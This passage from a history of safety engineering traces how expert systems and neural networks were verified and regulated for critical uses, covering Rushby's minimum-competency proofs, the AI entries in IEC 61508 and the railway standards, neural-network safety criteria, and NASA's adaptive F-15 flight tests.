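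A program that only advised a person could still, in practice, make the decision. In a footnote, Rushby reports folklore that users either rely on such aids completely or ignore them. When users rely on them completely, the system is in effect autonomous and the person only presses the buttons. Johnson reached a similar conclusion for aircraft. She argued that in many emergencies a pilot must follow the system's advice quickly, without time to consider how the system arrived at it, and that a pilot who had the time would not have needed the advice.

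The expert who reviewed R1's configurations neither ignored them nor accepted them unchanged, so the folklore is too simple to be a general law. But unlike Johnson's pilot, he worked at a desk, on a task he knew how to do himself, and could take his time.

### How badly may it perform?

Rushby mainly proposed dividing an AI system's requirements by how precisely people can state them. *Service requirements* cover ordinary matters such as input format, response speed and the explanations the program must offer. Developers can specify and test these as they would for any other software. *Competency requirements* concern knowledge and skill and may have to stay vague, for example "diagnose faults in this machine as well as the factory's experts do".

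Rushby then divided the competency requirements into desired competency, which is how well the system should perform, and minimum competency, which is how badly it is allowed to perform. The minimum competency requirement has much in common with a safety requirement. He expected the use of AI in critical work to depend less on informal evidence of skill than on guarantees about its worst behaviour.

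AALPS, an expert system from Rushby's institute, SRI, shows the difference. It planned how to load tanks, helicopters and other army equipment into transport aircraft. Nobody could say exactly what the best loading plan was, or check whether a given plan was the best. But a plan for a parachute drop must meet a precise minimum requirement, that the aircraft stays balanced while heavy vehicles move through it and out of the door. A second program can check any plan by calculating the centre of gravity at every stage of unloading, much as Elektra's safety bag checked each railway command. A mathematical proof that AALPS always meets the requirement, if anyone could produce one, would cover every plan in advance.

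Programs that classify things are harder to check. If a program decides whether an approaching aircraft is friendly or hostile, its rules already contain everything known about the question, so there is no independent standard to check them against. Rushby suggested partial requirements, such as "an aircraft that has locked its fire-control radar on you is hostile, whatever else you know about it". He mentioned a claim that British ships in the Falklands War of 1982 did not classify incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because the radar signature belonged to an ally, France. His rule would exclude one kind of mistake and leave many others. Similarly, a medical program like MYCIN can be given the precise minimum requirement "never prescribe a drug to which the patient is allergic", but checking that it never misses a treatable infection is no easier than checking the diagnosis.

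Rushby looked for ways to test desired competency without taking up experts' time. If engineers have a good mathematical model of an electrical circuit, they can put a fault into the model, give the resulting symptoms to the expert system and see whether it finds the fault. A computer can repeat this thousands of times. Engineers could also compare the expert system with a weighted sum of a few measurements. In a study of hailstorm forecasts, researchers fitted one such formula to the judgements of each of seven forecasters. On 75 storms, six of the seven formulas did better than an expert system built for the same task. On a larger set of 453 storms, the expert system beat all the formulas, including one that the researchers had fitted to the actual outcomes of the 75 storms. That formula came closest, with a skill score of 0.36 against the expert system's 0.38. The formulas could not explain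 their forecasts or recognise exceptional cases, but they were far cheaper, and a small change in the inputs to a weighted sum never causes a large change in its result.

### A proof about grocery bags

Rushby used a toy expert system from a textbook by Patrick Winston to show how a proof of minimum competency might work. The program packs groceries into bags. Three of its rules, slightly shortened, are:

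- **B4:** When packing large items, put a large item into a bag that is empty or holds large items, if the bag is not yet full.
- **B8:** When packing medium items, put a medium item into a bag that is empty or holds medium items, if the bag is not yet full.
- **B12:** When packing small items, put a small item into any bag that is not yet full.

A bag is full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium items or 24 small ones, or a mixture that takes up the same space. No large item weighs more than 4 lb, and no medium or small item weighs more than 2 lb. A bag may break at 30 lb. The minimum competency requirement is therefore that every bag always weighs less than 30 lb.

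Testing every case is impossible because the six products sold by the shop in the example allow about 8 × 10⁷⁷ possible orders, even if nobody buys more than 100 items. Rushby used induction instead. If the bags are safe at the start and no rule can make a safe bag unsafe, they stay safe. The bags are safe at the start because they are empty and weigh nothing, so only the three rules need to be examined.

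Rule B4 adds a large item only if the bag holds at most five others. These weigh no more than 5 × 4 = 20 lb, so the bag weighs at most 24 lb afterwards and the rule passes. Rule B8 adds a medium item to at most 11 others, which weigh no more than 11 × 2 = 22 lb, so the bag again weighs at most 24 lb and this rule also passes.

Rule B12 fails because it can make a bag too heavy. A bag holding 14 small items of 2 lb each weighs 28 lb, which is safe, and has room for ten more. The rule allows another item, which brings the weight to 30 lb. If the program filled the bag, the bag would weigh 48 lb. Rushby says the shop must either buy stronger bags or restrict the rule.

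None of the automatic checks on rule bases would have found this, because the three rules do not contradict or duplicate one another or form a loop. Someone can find the danger only by stating what must not happen and checking the rules against it. The proof is short and covers every possible order.

The proof holds only under its assumptions. If the shop starts to sell a large item that weighs 5 lb, rule B4 can fill a bag to 30 lb as well, even though the program has not changed. The proof verifies the rules against a description of the shop, and somebody still has to validate that description. The proof also assumes that the inference engine applies the rules as written and that nothing else puts items into bags. Rushby criticised the languages of the time on this point because few were defined precisely enough to support a proof.

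### The least "AI-like" behaviour

Rushby argued that a system that advises pilots in an emergency should give equivalent answers to equivalent inputs, and should always give some answer. Purists in AI objected that people do not behave like this, so programs should not have to. Rushby accepted the objection for research but not for serious use, and concluded that "software with the most stringent requirements should exhibit the least 'AI-like' behavior". For critical applications, he recommended abandoning rule-based systems whose rules were not based on a causal model.

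He compared rules to assembly language, low-level code that few people can read with understanding. He argued that developers should write down a model of the aircraft or the power supply, let experts examine it, and derive the rules from it. One objection was that human experts often have no explicit model either. He answered that they have common sense and self-awareness, and that society forgives them mistakes that it does not forgive in machines.

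This would have excluded much of what made expert systems attractive. Engineers understand a power supply because people designed it, but in 1988 nobody had a comparable model of meningitis, which is why MYCIN's developers had turned to rules of thumb. Rushby advised that expert systems in such fields might be interesting research but were not ready for serious use. A hospital could fairly reply that its patients still needed treatment and that its doctors also reasoned from rules of thumb. Whether to use such a system depends largely on how well people already do the work, as in Littlewood and Strigini's example of robot surgery.

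### Bad habits or a bad technology?

Chris Culbert, Gary Riley and Robert Savely of NASA's Johnson Space Center were more optimistic in *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems* (1987). They blamed most of the difficulty of verification on the way people developed these programs. Developers built a prototype, showed it to an expert, added rules and repeated the process, often without ever writing down requirements. The three argued that if developers documented the requirements properly, verification would be possible and might even be easier than for conventional code. NASA already had panels that reviewed flight techniques, and these panels could review the rules.

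Rushby agreed with much of this. He regarded the lack of orderly development as an accident of culture and history, and wrote that recognising the value of prototypes "does not sanction their release as products". The disagreement is about which problems would remain after development habits improved. A flight panel can check a rule that expresses a written procedure by comparing the two. If a rule records an expert's hunch, the panel can only judge whether it sounds right, and will have trouble seeing how it interacts with hundreds of others. Johnson thought that separating knowledge from algorithm might help validation, but found that line-by-line reviews worked less well for knowledge bases because of this difficulty.

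In a later survey, *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, Lydiard (1992) took a view closer to that of Culbert and his colleagues. Lydiard concluded that many of the difficulties came from the complexity of the systems and how they were developed, rather than from the choice of technology. But Lydiard also observed that experts often make judgements by criteria that nobody has put into words, which makes it hard to write a clear specification, however disciplined the developers are.

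### A vicious circle

In 1987 Christopher Green and Marlene Keyes explained why so few people checked expert systems. Customers did not ask for verification and validation because no one knew how to do them, and developers saw no reason to learn because customers did not ask. Rushby quotes them with approval, and Lewey Gilstrap, a contractor for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, cited them in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*. Gilstrap described changes to Goddard's development method that would make written requirements compulsory for highly critical projects. He opposed fixed standards for testing, however, because there was not yet enough experience to base them on.

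NASA and IBM then surveyed developers about their practices. French, Culbert and Hamilton report in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation* that fewer than half of the projects had any documented requirements, and over 60% had trouble determining how much of the system their tests covered. Interviews showed that many developers did not know the existing techniques for measuring this. Many were experts in their field with little programming experience. The finished systems were generally less accurate or reliable than people had expected, although the survey could not show whether the systems were poor or the expectations too high.

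If habits were the problem, teaching might solve it, so the group developed a four-day workshop that summarised more than fifty techniques and taught it to many NASA developers. Several weeks later, the group contacted a small sample of former students, most of whom had not yet had a chance to use any of the techniques. The group therefore worked directly with two projects and tried to introduce Rushby's division of requirements.

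The first project was a program that helped flight controllers notice failures in the Space Shuttle's electrical system. Its developers had been testing it with simulations and about ten special cases, and considered the testing finished when the program passed them all. French and his fellow consultants persuaded them to write down requirements and to plan a statistical test that would include at least one failure on every electrical line and let them estimate the program's reliability. When the consultants left after six to eight months, the requirements and design were in draft and formal testing had not begun. The developers did not seem to be following the method as closely as the consultants had hoped.

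The other project concerned prototypes for the control centre of the planned space station. Each had to meet minimum requirements for both service and competency before controllers could rely on it. No prototype reached this test, mainly because the station's design had changed in the meantime. French and colleagues called their results moderately successful at best. They blamed the short time available and the fact that no organisation required the projects to continue with the method. This missing requirement is the last link in Green and Keyes's circle. Neither project had carried minimum competency through to a finished system, so the method had not failed in practice.

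In March 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the last of eight volumes on how to check expert systems and conventional software, from a project it had sponsored with the Electric Power Research Institute. *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software* (Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, 1995) gave the nuclear industry written guidance, but it was a contractor's report and did not by itself oblige power station owners to check anything. The bibliography, which fills the eighth volume, includes a 1992 article on diagnosing the state of a nuclear power plant with a neural network, which has no rules to check.

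## The second AI winter and the safety standards of the 1990s

In 1985, companies around the world spent over a billion dollars on AI, much of it on expert systems. By 1995, when the nuclear industry received its guidelines for checking expert systems, the market for them had collapsed.

The makers of Lisp machines were the first part of the industry to fail. These were expensive computers built to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research, and many developers of expert systems worked on them. In 1987 the market for them, worth about half a billion dollars, disappeared within a year because ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could now run the same programs. Customers could move their expert systems to the cheaper machines, so this failure alone did not discredit the programs.

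The cost of maintaining large rule bases did more damage to the reputation of expert systems. R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation used under the name XCON, had been the industry's great success, saving the company an estimated $40 million over six years. By the early 1990s even XCON had become too expensive to keep up to date. It could not learn, so people had to revise its rules by hand. It could also make absurd mistakes when given unusual inputs.

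Governments had also funded AI research that did not deliver what researchers had promised. In 1983 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which had spent $100 million on 92 projects by 1985. A new head of the responsible office, who regarded expert systems as merely clever programming, severely cut AI funding from 1987. Projects to build an assistant for pilots and a self-driving land vehicle survived the cuts, but neither delivered a finished system. Japan's Fifth Generation project, for which the government had set aside $850 million, ended in 1992 without producing the planned machines that could converse and interpret pictures.

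According to *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. Investors stopped funding start-ups, and groups inside companies could no longer get funding by calling their work AI. Some groups continued their work under other names. During the 1990s, for example, companies sold rule-based programs as "business logic".

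### A commercial failure

The causes the column describes are slumping sales, a change of fashion and a shortage of grants, not accidents. None of the well-known software accidents of the 1980s involved an expert system. The most notorious involved the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that ran conventional software and gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

This is poor evidence that expert systems were safe, because few of them were used where a failure could hurt anyone. MYCIN, REACTOR and Faultfinder never went into service. Elektra did, and railways kept installing it long after the market for expert systems collapsed.

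Commercial failures and safety problems had some causes in common. Rules that interact in unforeseen ways and absurd answers to unusual inputs make a program both expensive to maintain and hard to assure. Customers could therefore give up on expert systems for reasons that would also have worried a safety assessor, even if no one had been injured.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

Safety engineering also went through an upheaval in these years, for reasons unrelated to AI. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 men. A maintenance crew had removed a safety valve from a pump and closed the opening with a metal plate. When another pump failed that evening, the night shift started the first one, apparently unaware that its valve was missing, and gas escaped and ignited.

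Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. He recommended that the operator of every platform submit a safety case to the regulator. The operator would have to show that it had identified and controlled the major hazards, that its management could keep them under control, and that the crew would have a refuge where they could survive until they could evacuate. The British government wrote this duty into regulations in 1992.

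Before the Cullen inquiry, Britain already required nuclear operators to justify the safety of their plants in writing, and since 1984 it had required the same of the owners of its most hazardous chemical works. The inquiry extended the practice to a large industry, offshore oil and gas, and made it widely known. It also made operators responsible for looking for hazards, because they had to work out what could go wrong on a particular platform before they could argue that it was safe. An inspector checking detailed rules can find only the violations those rules anticipate.

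An assurance case for software follows the same pattern. During the 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed a notation for drawing such an argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. For a guard like Elektra's safety bag, the main claim might be that no signal ever clears while a train occupies the route. It would need three supporting claims: the rules cover every section of track, the inference engine applies the rules as written, and the track sensors report trains correctly. A review of the rules could support the first claim, tests or a proof the second, and failure records the third. An assessor can use the tree to look for weaknesses, such as a sensor that has never operated in heavy snow.

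The safety case method depends on honest authors, since people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A later review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

The UK Ministry of Defence took a more prescriptive approach to software. In 1991 it issued two interim standards, Defence Standard 00-56 on hazard analysis and 00-55 on safety-critical software. Standard 00-55 required suppliers to specify the software in mathematical notation and verify it with mathematical arguments, and a 1997 revision also required a safety case. Few expert systems could have met these demands, since most projects in the NASA and IBM survey had no written requirements, let alone mathematical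 ones.

### From hazard to integrity level

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) produced the standard that most influenced the later use of AI, IEC 61508. It released the software part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), in December of that year. Other industries, including machinery and chemical processing, derived their own standards from IEC 61508.

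In IEC 61508, the SIL of a safety function depends on how much risk it has to remove. Suppose the pressure in a boiler rises dangerously once every five years, and the owner can tolerate an explosion no more than once in 2,500 years. The automatic shut-off may then fail no more than once in 500 demands. This puts it at SIL 2, which covers functions that may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands.

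Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of many similar valves, but they have no such records for a new program. Its mistakes are present from the start and stay hidden until an input triggers them. For software, the standard therefore lists development techniques and grades each one at each SIL. "HR" means highly recommended, "R" means recommended, a row of dashes means no recommendation either way, and "NR" means not recommended.

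### The entry on artificial intelligence

AI appears in Table A.2 of the software part, which lists techniques for designing a program's architecture. The fifth row, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", has dashes at SIL 1 and NR at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The boiler's shut-off is at SIL 2, the lowest level at which developers should avoid the technique.

"Fault correction" suggests a program that detects a failure and finds a way to keep the system safe, as REACTOR did when it looked for equipment that could still cool a damaged reactor. The phrase does not obviously cover a program whose main task is to recognise a pedestrian or steer a vehicle.

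A separate part of the standard describes each technique, and its entry on AI is surprisingly favourable. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker, quotes the entry's statement that "supervisory actions may be supported by artificial intelligence (AI) based systems". The entry describes these systems working in diverse channels, like the two in Elektra. The stated reason is that developers can derive the rules directly from the specification and check them against it. The committee was evidently thinking of expert systems, since developers do not derive a neural network's weights from a specification.

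Why, then, did the committee advise against AI at three of the four levels? Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, find the reasons in a second table in the 2010 edition, which relates each technique to the properties that software should have. AI may make it harder to achieve:

- correctness with respect to the software's safety requirements
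- freedom from faults in the design itself
- simplicity, so that people can understand the program
- predictable behaviour
- a design that people can verify and test.

Rushby had made most of these complaints about rule-based systems in 1988. They concern what engineers can know about a program, so a record of accident-free service would not resolve them. They also apply at least as strongly to neural networks, whichever kind of system the committee had in mind.

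European railways followed with their own software standard, *EN 50128* (2001), from CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards. Its tables of techniques are in a binding annex. It was stricter than IEC 61508 and advised against AI for fault correction at SIL 1 as well. CENELEC's successor standard, EN 50716 (*Railway Applications*, 2023), keeps these grades but widens the table entry to "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning".

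The railway table gives AI the same grade as dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system redistributes its work among the parts that still function after a failure. Two methods of recovering from errors by changing the program's state also have this grade. All four techniques can make behaviour after a fault hard to predict.

The same table recommends safety bags at every SIL. Elektra's engineers had written their safety bag as an expert system, so the railway standard recommended their architecture but discouraged the technique they had used to build it. The standard also favours decision tables for writing requirements, and highly recommends them at SIL 3 and 4. A small rule base that someone has checked for gaps and conflicts is much like a decision table. Whether the entry on AI applied to a program could therefore depend partly on what its developers called it, and after 1987 they had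 good commercial reasons not to call it AI.

### What "not recommended" requires

Developers may still use a technique graded NR (not recommended). EN 50128 requires them to explain their reasons, according to *CENELEC EN 50128*, a guide from AdaCore, which sells programming tools. EN 50716 requires them to put these reasons in the software quality assurance plan or a document it refers to. IEC 61508 calls for the reasons to be given during safety planning and agreed with the assessor, who judges independently whether the software meets the standard.

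EN 50716 lists approved combinations of techniques. One combination for SIL 3 and 4 consists of defensive programming (code that checks for abnormal data and reacts safely), separately written versions of the program, fully defined interfaces, a structured design method and one more technique from a short list. If developers use an approved combination, the assessor must accept the choice and may check only whether they applied it correctly. If they use another combination, they must justify it and risk the assessor rejecting it.

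Suppose a signalling company wants to use a neural network to detect obstacles at a level crossing. It could spend years developing the network and the argument for it, and then have an assessor reject it. Its engineers would have to justify the network without a specification to trace into the code or an agreed method of testing, while a competitor with an ordinary program would have both. No rule prevents the company from trying, but its managers would need a strong reason to fund the attempt.

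### Where the entry does not apply

IEC 61508 leaves the choice open at SIL 1, as does the railway standard for software of "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1. Neither entry restricts programs outside the safety functions, as long as their errors cannot interfere with those functions.

Tools used during development are another exception. In April 2026 the European committee circulated a draft amendment to CENELEC's *Railway Applications* to clear up misunderstandings about AI. According to the draft, the table covers the architecture of functions that run in the finished system and does not directly apply to support tools or to producing source code. An engineer may therefore use AI to draft a test for a signalling program, but the standard's other requirements for tools still apply.

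The words "fault correction" left another apparent gap in IEC 61508. A developer could argue that the entry does not apply to a network for recognising obstacles, because the network does not correct faults. This argument would achieve little, because the developer would still have to meet the standard's general requirements for specification, verification and testing, which are difficult to satisfy with learned software. It would also seem odd to trust AI with the main safety function while distrusting it as an aid to correcting faults.

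### A ban or a warning?

Writers disagree about how strongly the entry discourages AI. Sovrano and Masetti write that IEC 61508 and the standards derived from it "practically forbid" AI in many critical infrastructures. Wang and Chung omit the levels and state that the standard does not recommend AI in electronic safety-related systems. Milburn and Erskine (2019), writing about autonomous railways, give the exact levels and conclude that the approach to functional safety will have to adapt if AI takes over the work of drivers and signallers. The engineer at Analog Devices also gives the levels, and sees the favourable description of AI in supervisory roles as a reason to hope for change.

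These readings differ mainly in whether they describe the standard's text or its effect. The text allows a developer to use AI at SIL 4 with a good enough justification. For most of the standard's history, however, there was no accepted way to produce that justification for a learned program, so safety engineers would probably have advised against using one.

The meaning of "artificial intelligence" also shifted while the entry stayed in place. Nordland (2004), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Safe?*, drew attention to systems that use feedback from their earlier behaviour to change how they react to the same input. If a program keeps learning this way in service, tests done before installation no longer describe it fully. Fixed rule bases and neural networks whose training has stopped do not have this problem, but the entry gives all three kinds of system the same grade.

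ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, did not mention AI when it first appeared in 2011, and this omission caused just as much disagreement. Sovrano and Masetti concluded that car makers were free to use AI, because nothing in the standard advised against it. The engineer at Analog Devices reasoned that, in theory, the general standard still applied to anything the car standard did not cover, so AI would not be recommended above SIL 1. He had also noticed that car makers were already using AI widely.

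## Neural networks in industry and flight, and autonomy in space, 1993 to 2011

While the standards discouraged AI in safety functions, companies were trying neural networks in other work. Tech Monitor described a British system to reduce false alarms in hospital intensive care units, and another to monitor the condition of machinery at Blyth Power Station. *Industrial application of neural networks* (Lennox et al., 2001) summarised a two-year programme in which the University of Newcastle, the computer services company EDS and 24 other companies studied networks for monitoring and controlling industrial processes.

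In the same year the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published Paulo Lisboa's review *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks*. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, cited it as an extensive survey of such uses and named medicine, process control and defence as typical areas. They added that the networks only advised people, because nobody had yet produced a convincing safety argument for giving them a larger role.

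A network in an advisory role can still cause harm. A nurse can overrule a bad recommendation, but if the network mistakes a real alarm for a false one and silences it, the nurse sees no decision to overrule.

### What a safety argument would need

Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly worked at the University of York, where researchers had developed the tree notation for safety cases. They complained that most work on neural networks for critical uses only tried to make them more accurate. Some developers, for example, trained several different networks and combined their answers. This reduced errors on test data, but nobody could say what function any of the networks computed.

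Kurd and Kelly drew a tree whose top claim is that a network is acceptably safe for a specified function in a particular setting. They meant it for cases where conventional software could not offer the same advantages. Four criteria support the claim. For an imaginary network that sets the fuel valve of a gas turbine, they would be:

1. The network gives the correct valve setting for each input, or at least does so for a part of the task in which engineers have found and dealt with every hazard. Engineers should show this by analysing the network's internal structure, since observing its outputs is not enough.
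2. Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable. If it goes on learning in service, new experience of hot weather must not spoil what it already does correctly in cold weather.
3. It tolerates faulty inputs, such as a negative shaft speed from a broken sensor. It must detect and suppress them, or else remain in a safe state. Some applications may not need this criterion.
4. It never produces a hazardous output, whatever the input. A monitor could enforce this by keeping the valve within fixed limits.

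The fourth criterion closely resembles Rushby's minimum competency and is the easiest to meet, because a guard can enforce it without knowledge of the weights. The first is the hardest, because without a written specification "correct" has a definite meaning only for the examples engineers have collected. Kurd and Kelly set out goals but left most of the evidence for later work.

The York group then designed a network to meet such goals, which they called a Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network. It is a fuzzy self-organising map, a type of network whose units can be read as if-then rules. In a simplified version for the turbine, two of the rules might be "if the shaft speed is near 60%, open the valve to 40%" and "if the shaft speed is near 80%, open the valve to 55%". At a speed of 65%, three-quarters of the way towards the first rule, the network mixes the two answers in proportion:

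0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 55 = 43.75%.

Training can adjust the rules, but only within limits that engineers derive from a hazard analysis. Suppose the valve must never open beyond 70%. If each rule's output is capped at 70%, a weighted average of those outputs cannot exceed 70% either. This proof holds for every input and any amount of further training, much as Rushby's proof about grocery bags held for every order.

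The proof does not show that 43.75% is the right setting. It also does not cover hazards that the analysis missed, such as a valve that opens too quickly, which would need its own limit. The rules stay readable only while there are few of them. With four inputs and five ranges for each, a complete set has 625 rules, more than MYCIN had.

Kurd and Kelly accepted that making a network safer might reduce its performance. The simplest restriction is to stop the network learning once it is in service, so that the evidence gathered beforehand stays valid. But the network then loses the ability to adapt to a changing machine, which was one of the reasons for using a network.

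### Inputs unlike the training data

Researchers at Aston University in Birmingham treated neural networks as statistical models, whose errors people can estimate even if they cannot interpret the weights. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (2000), by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, describes the assessment method they developed with the inspection company Lloyd's Register. One of its main tools is novelty detection, which Christopher Bishop had proposed in 1994 for checking neural networks. A novelty detector flags inputs that are unlike the training data, because training has hardly constrained how the network will respond to them.

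Suppose a network predicts the exhaust temperature of a ship's engine from its load. Its training examples have loads of 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90% of the maximum. A simple detector scores a new load by adding a contribution from each example, which for an example d percentage points away is

e^(−d²/50).

An example at the same load therefore contributes 1, one 5 points away contributes 0.61, and one 15 points away contributes 0.01.

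| New load | Where it lies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | Among the lower examples | 2.47 |
| 95% | Just above the highest example | 0.75 |
| 55% | In the gap between the two groups | 0.02 |

The training loads all score at least 1.75. If the engineers set the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags only the 55% load. A check on the range of the training data would instead accept 55% and reject 95%. This is why Nabney and colleagues defined safe interpolation by the density of nearby examples, rather than by whether a new input lies between old ones.

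Choosing the threshold is a matter of judgement, and if the engineers had chosen 1, the detector would have flagged a load of 95% too. The detector also checks only the inputs, so if a worn injector makes the engine run hotter at a load of 32%, it raises no alarm because the load is still close to the training examples. Nabney and colleagues therefore wanted operators to keep comparing the network's predictions with what happened. With dozens of inputs instead of one, almost every new case is far from all the examples in some respect, and density becomes much harder to estimate.

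A second tool is the error bar, a range of likely values around each prediction. It accounts for noise in the measurements and for uncertainty about the weights, since a different sample of examples would have produced different weights. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 °C and the weights add an independent uncertainty of 4 °C, the total is √(3² + 4²) = 5 °C, and the true temperature should lie within about 10 °C of the prediction 95% of the time. At a load of 55%, many curves fit the ten examples equally well, so the uncertainty from the weights grows and the error bar widens.

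### Two trials of the guidelines

The assessment guidelines cover both how developers built a network and how well it performs. Developers should keep the training data under the same control as other project documents, because the data have become part of the program. They should train the network several times from different random starting points, since a single run may settle on a poor solution. They should also record those starting points so that others can repeat the work. The software that trains and runs the network is quite small and is ordinary code that assessors can check by conventional methods.

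Nabney and colleagues tried the guidelines on two applications, with help from software assessors at Lloyd's Register. The first was Questar, a product already on sale that helped doctors diagnose sleep disorders from recordings of brain activity. An expert needed about an hour to classify a night of sleep by hand in 30-second steps. Questar took ten seconds using one-second steps, and its results agreed well with those of experts.

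The assessors praised the testing, which included a comparison with experts on 7,200 samples, but found important gaps. The developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project and had not asked doctors how serious each kind of mistake would be. Their error bars proved unreliable on new data. Questar tended to classify unfamiliar recordings as wakefulness and had no check for them. Nobody knew how it would respond to a different make of recorder.

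The other application was a prototype for controlling a car engine. Engine computers look up ignition timing and fuel quantity in tables that engineers fill in by experiment, and interpolate linearly between the entries. A network was meant to replace this linear interpolation with smooth curves. The assessors found good work on error bars, but no ranking of the aims of performance, economy and low emissions. The developers had also assumed that the noise was equally strong under all conditions, without testing this.

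Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors should be able to verify and validate a well-developed network about as effectively as conventional software. Two cases are weak support for this, particularly since one system came from Aston itself and the other only assisted doctors. The conclusion is plausible for modest requirements, but for strict ones testing is limited in the way Littlewood and Strigini had described. Even a perfect score on 7,200 independent samples would show, with 95% confidence, only that a network errs less than once in about 2,400 cases. Kurd and Kelly also objected that error bars may help with uncertain outputs but leave the network a black box.

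### A network at the controls of an F-15

The Aston group had put off studying networks that control a machine, because such a network's output changes the machine's behaviour, which then changes the network's next input. NASA was already working on these networks in its Intelligent Flight Control System project, which used a heavily modified F-15 fighter to test ways of helping pilots land damaged aircraft. SpaceNews explained that the project's first system combined a network trained before the flight with another that learned corrections to it in the air.

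The second system, described in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, 2006), flew in 2006. When the pilot moved the stick, a conventional controller calculated how an ideal aircraft would respond and which movements of the control surfaces should produce that response. It then measured the difference between the ideal and the actual response. Three small networks, for roll, pitch and yaw, added corrections to the controller's commands and adjusted their weights in flight to reduce the difference, without the system having to identify what had broken.

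Each network simply multiplied its inputs by weights and added up the results. Eighty times a second, the system changed every weight w at a rate of

−G(eb + L|e|w),

where e is the error, b is the input belonging to that weight, and G and L are constants. The first term changes the weight in the direction that reduces the error, and the second pulls it back towards zero so that it does not grow without limit.

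The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, so NASA restricted them. Each weight had a maximum size, and the networks ignored errors inside a "dead zone", which the engineers had set at 120% of the errors they saw in fairly aggressive simulated flying without a failure. A "floating limiter" monitored the corrections. It allowed rapid changes within a narrow window, which could drift slowly to follow a large, lasting correction such as a damaged aircraft might need. If a correction stayed at the edge of the window for too long, or crossed a fixed outer limit, the system switched itself off. The limiter measured only the size and speed of the corrections, so it could not detect whether the network had learned well.

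Switching off the experimental system was a safe response only because the damage was simulated. The flight computers imitated a jammed tail surface by holding the left stabilator, one of the two movable surfaces of the horizontal tail, in a fixed position. When the system disengaged, the pilot had a healthy F-15 with its normal controls. If the damage had been real, the aircraft would still have been damaged, and perhaps only the network had been keeping it under control.

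### What the flights showed

Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (excellent) to 10, where ratings below 4 count as good. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report these ratings for holding a precise position:

| Position of the jammed surface | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
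|---|---|---|---|
| Normal for level flight | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Normal for level flight | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from normal | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from normal | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from normal | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from normal | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The networks brought no consistent improvement. Pilot A noticed a livelier response in pitch when the surface was 2° from normal. In two of the tests, pilot B got into a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make it swing more.

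Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation largely to one pitch-network weight that fed the aircraft's rolling motion into its pitch control. According to their calculations, a weight in the roll network could have cancelled the effect if it had grown. It did not grow because the roll errors stayed within the dead zone, which was meant to keep the network from learning too much, even during the oscillation. The engineers could find the cause by going through the pitch network's weights because there were only seven, but they could not have done this with thousands.

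The comparison also has weaknesses. Pilot A's rating for the first failure improved from 5 to 3 between two flights without the network contributing, evidently because he had learned to fly the aircraft in that state. The conventional controller also performed better than the engineers had expected, which left little for the networks to improve.

A second simulated failure made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the airflow. The networks' benefit was clearer in this case. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin, an angle that indicates how much extra delay a control loop can stand before it becomes unstable. At the most severe setting tested both ways, the margin was 17° with the networks off and 46° with them on.

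However, the weights kept changing when a pilot repeated a test of moving the stick back and forth faster and faster, and they made the controls respond more strongly. This brought the aircraft closer to its ideal response but reduced another safety margin, and could eventually have made its structure vibrate. The networks were learning to reduce the error, and nothing in the system measured the margin. The 46° figure comes from a calculation with the weights held at their average values, so it describes the aircraft at only one stage of learning. Kurd and Kelly's second criterion implies that a safety case would need a figure for every stage the network might reach.

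Bomben and colleagues also found that the system needed a lot of tuning to work throughout its range of speeds and altitudes. They said this contradicted the promise that it could cope with unforeseen failures. NASA continued the work, and *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes improved versions.

### Remote Agent takes over a spacecraft

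Seven years before those flights, NASA had let a very different kind of AI, Remote Agent, control the space probe Deep Space 1. Remote Agent reasoned from explicit descriptions of the spacecraft, much as Rushby had recommended in 1988. Ground controllers could give it a goal for the coming week, such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine 90% of the time, without listing the commands. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, describes its three parts: a planner that scheduled tasks, an executive that turned the tasks into commands, and a diagnostic program called Livingstone that compared sensor readings with its model of the spacecraft to find faults and suggest repairs.

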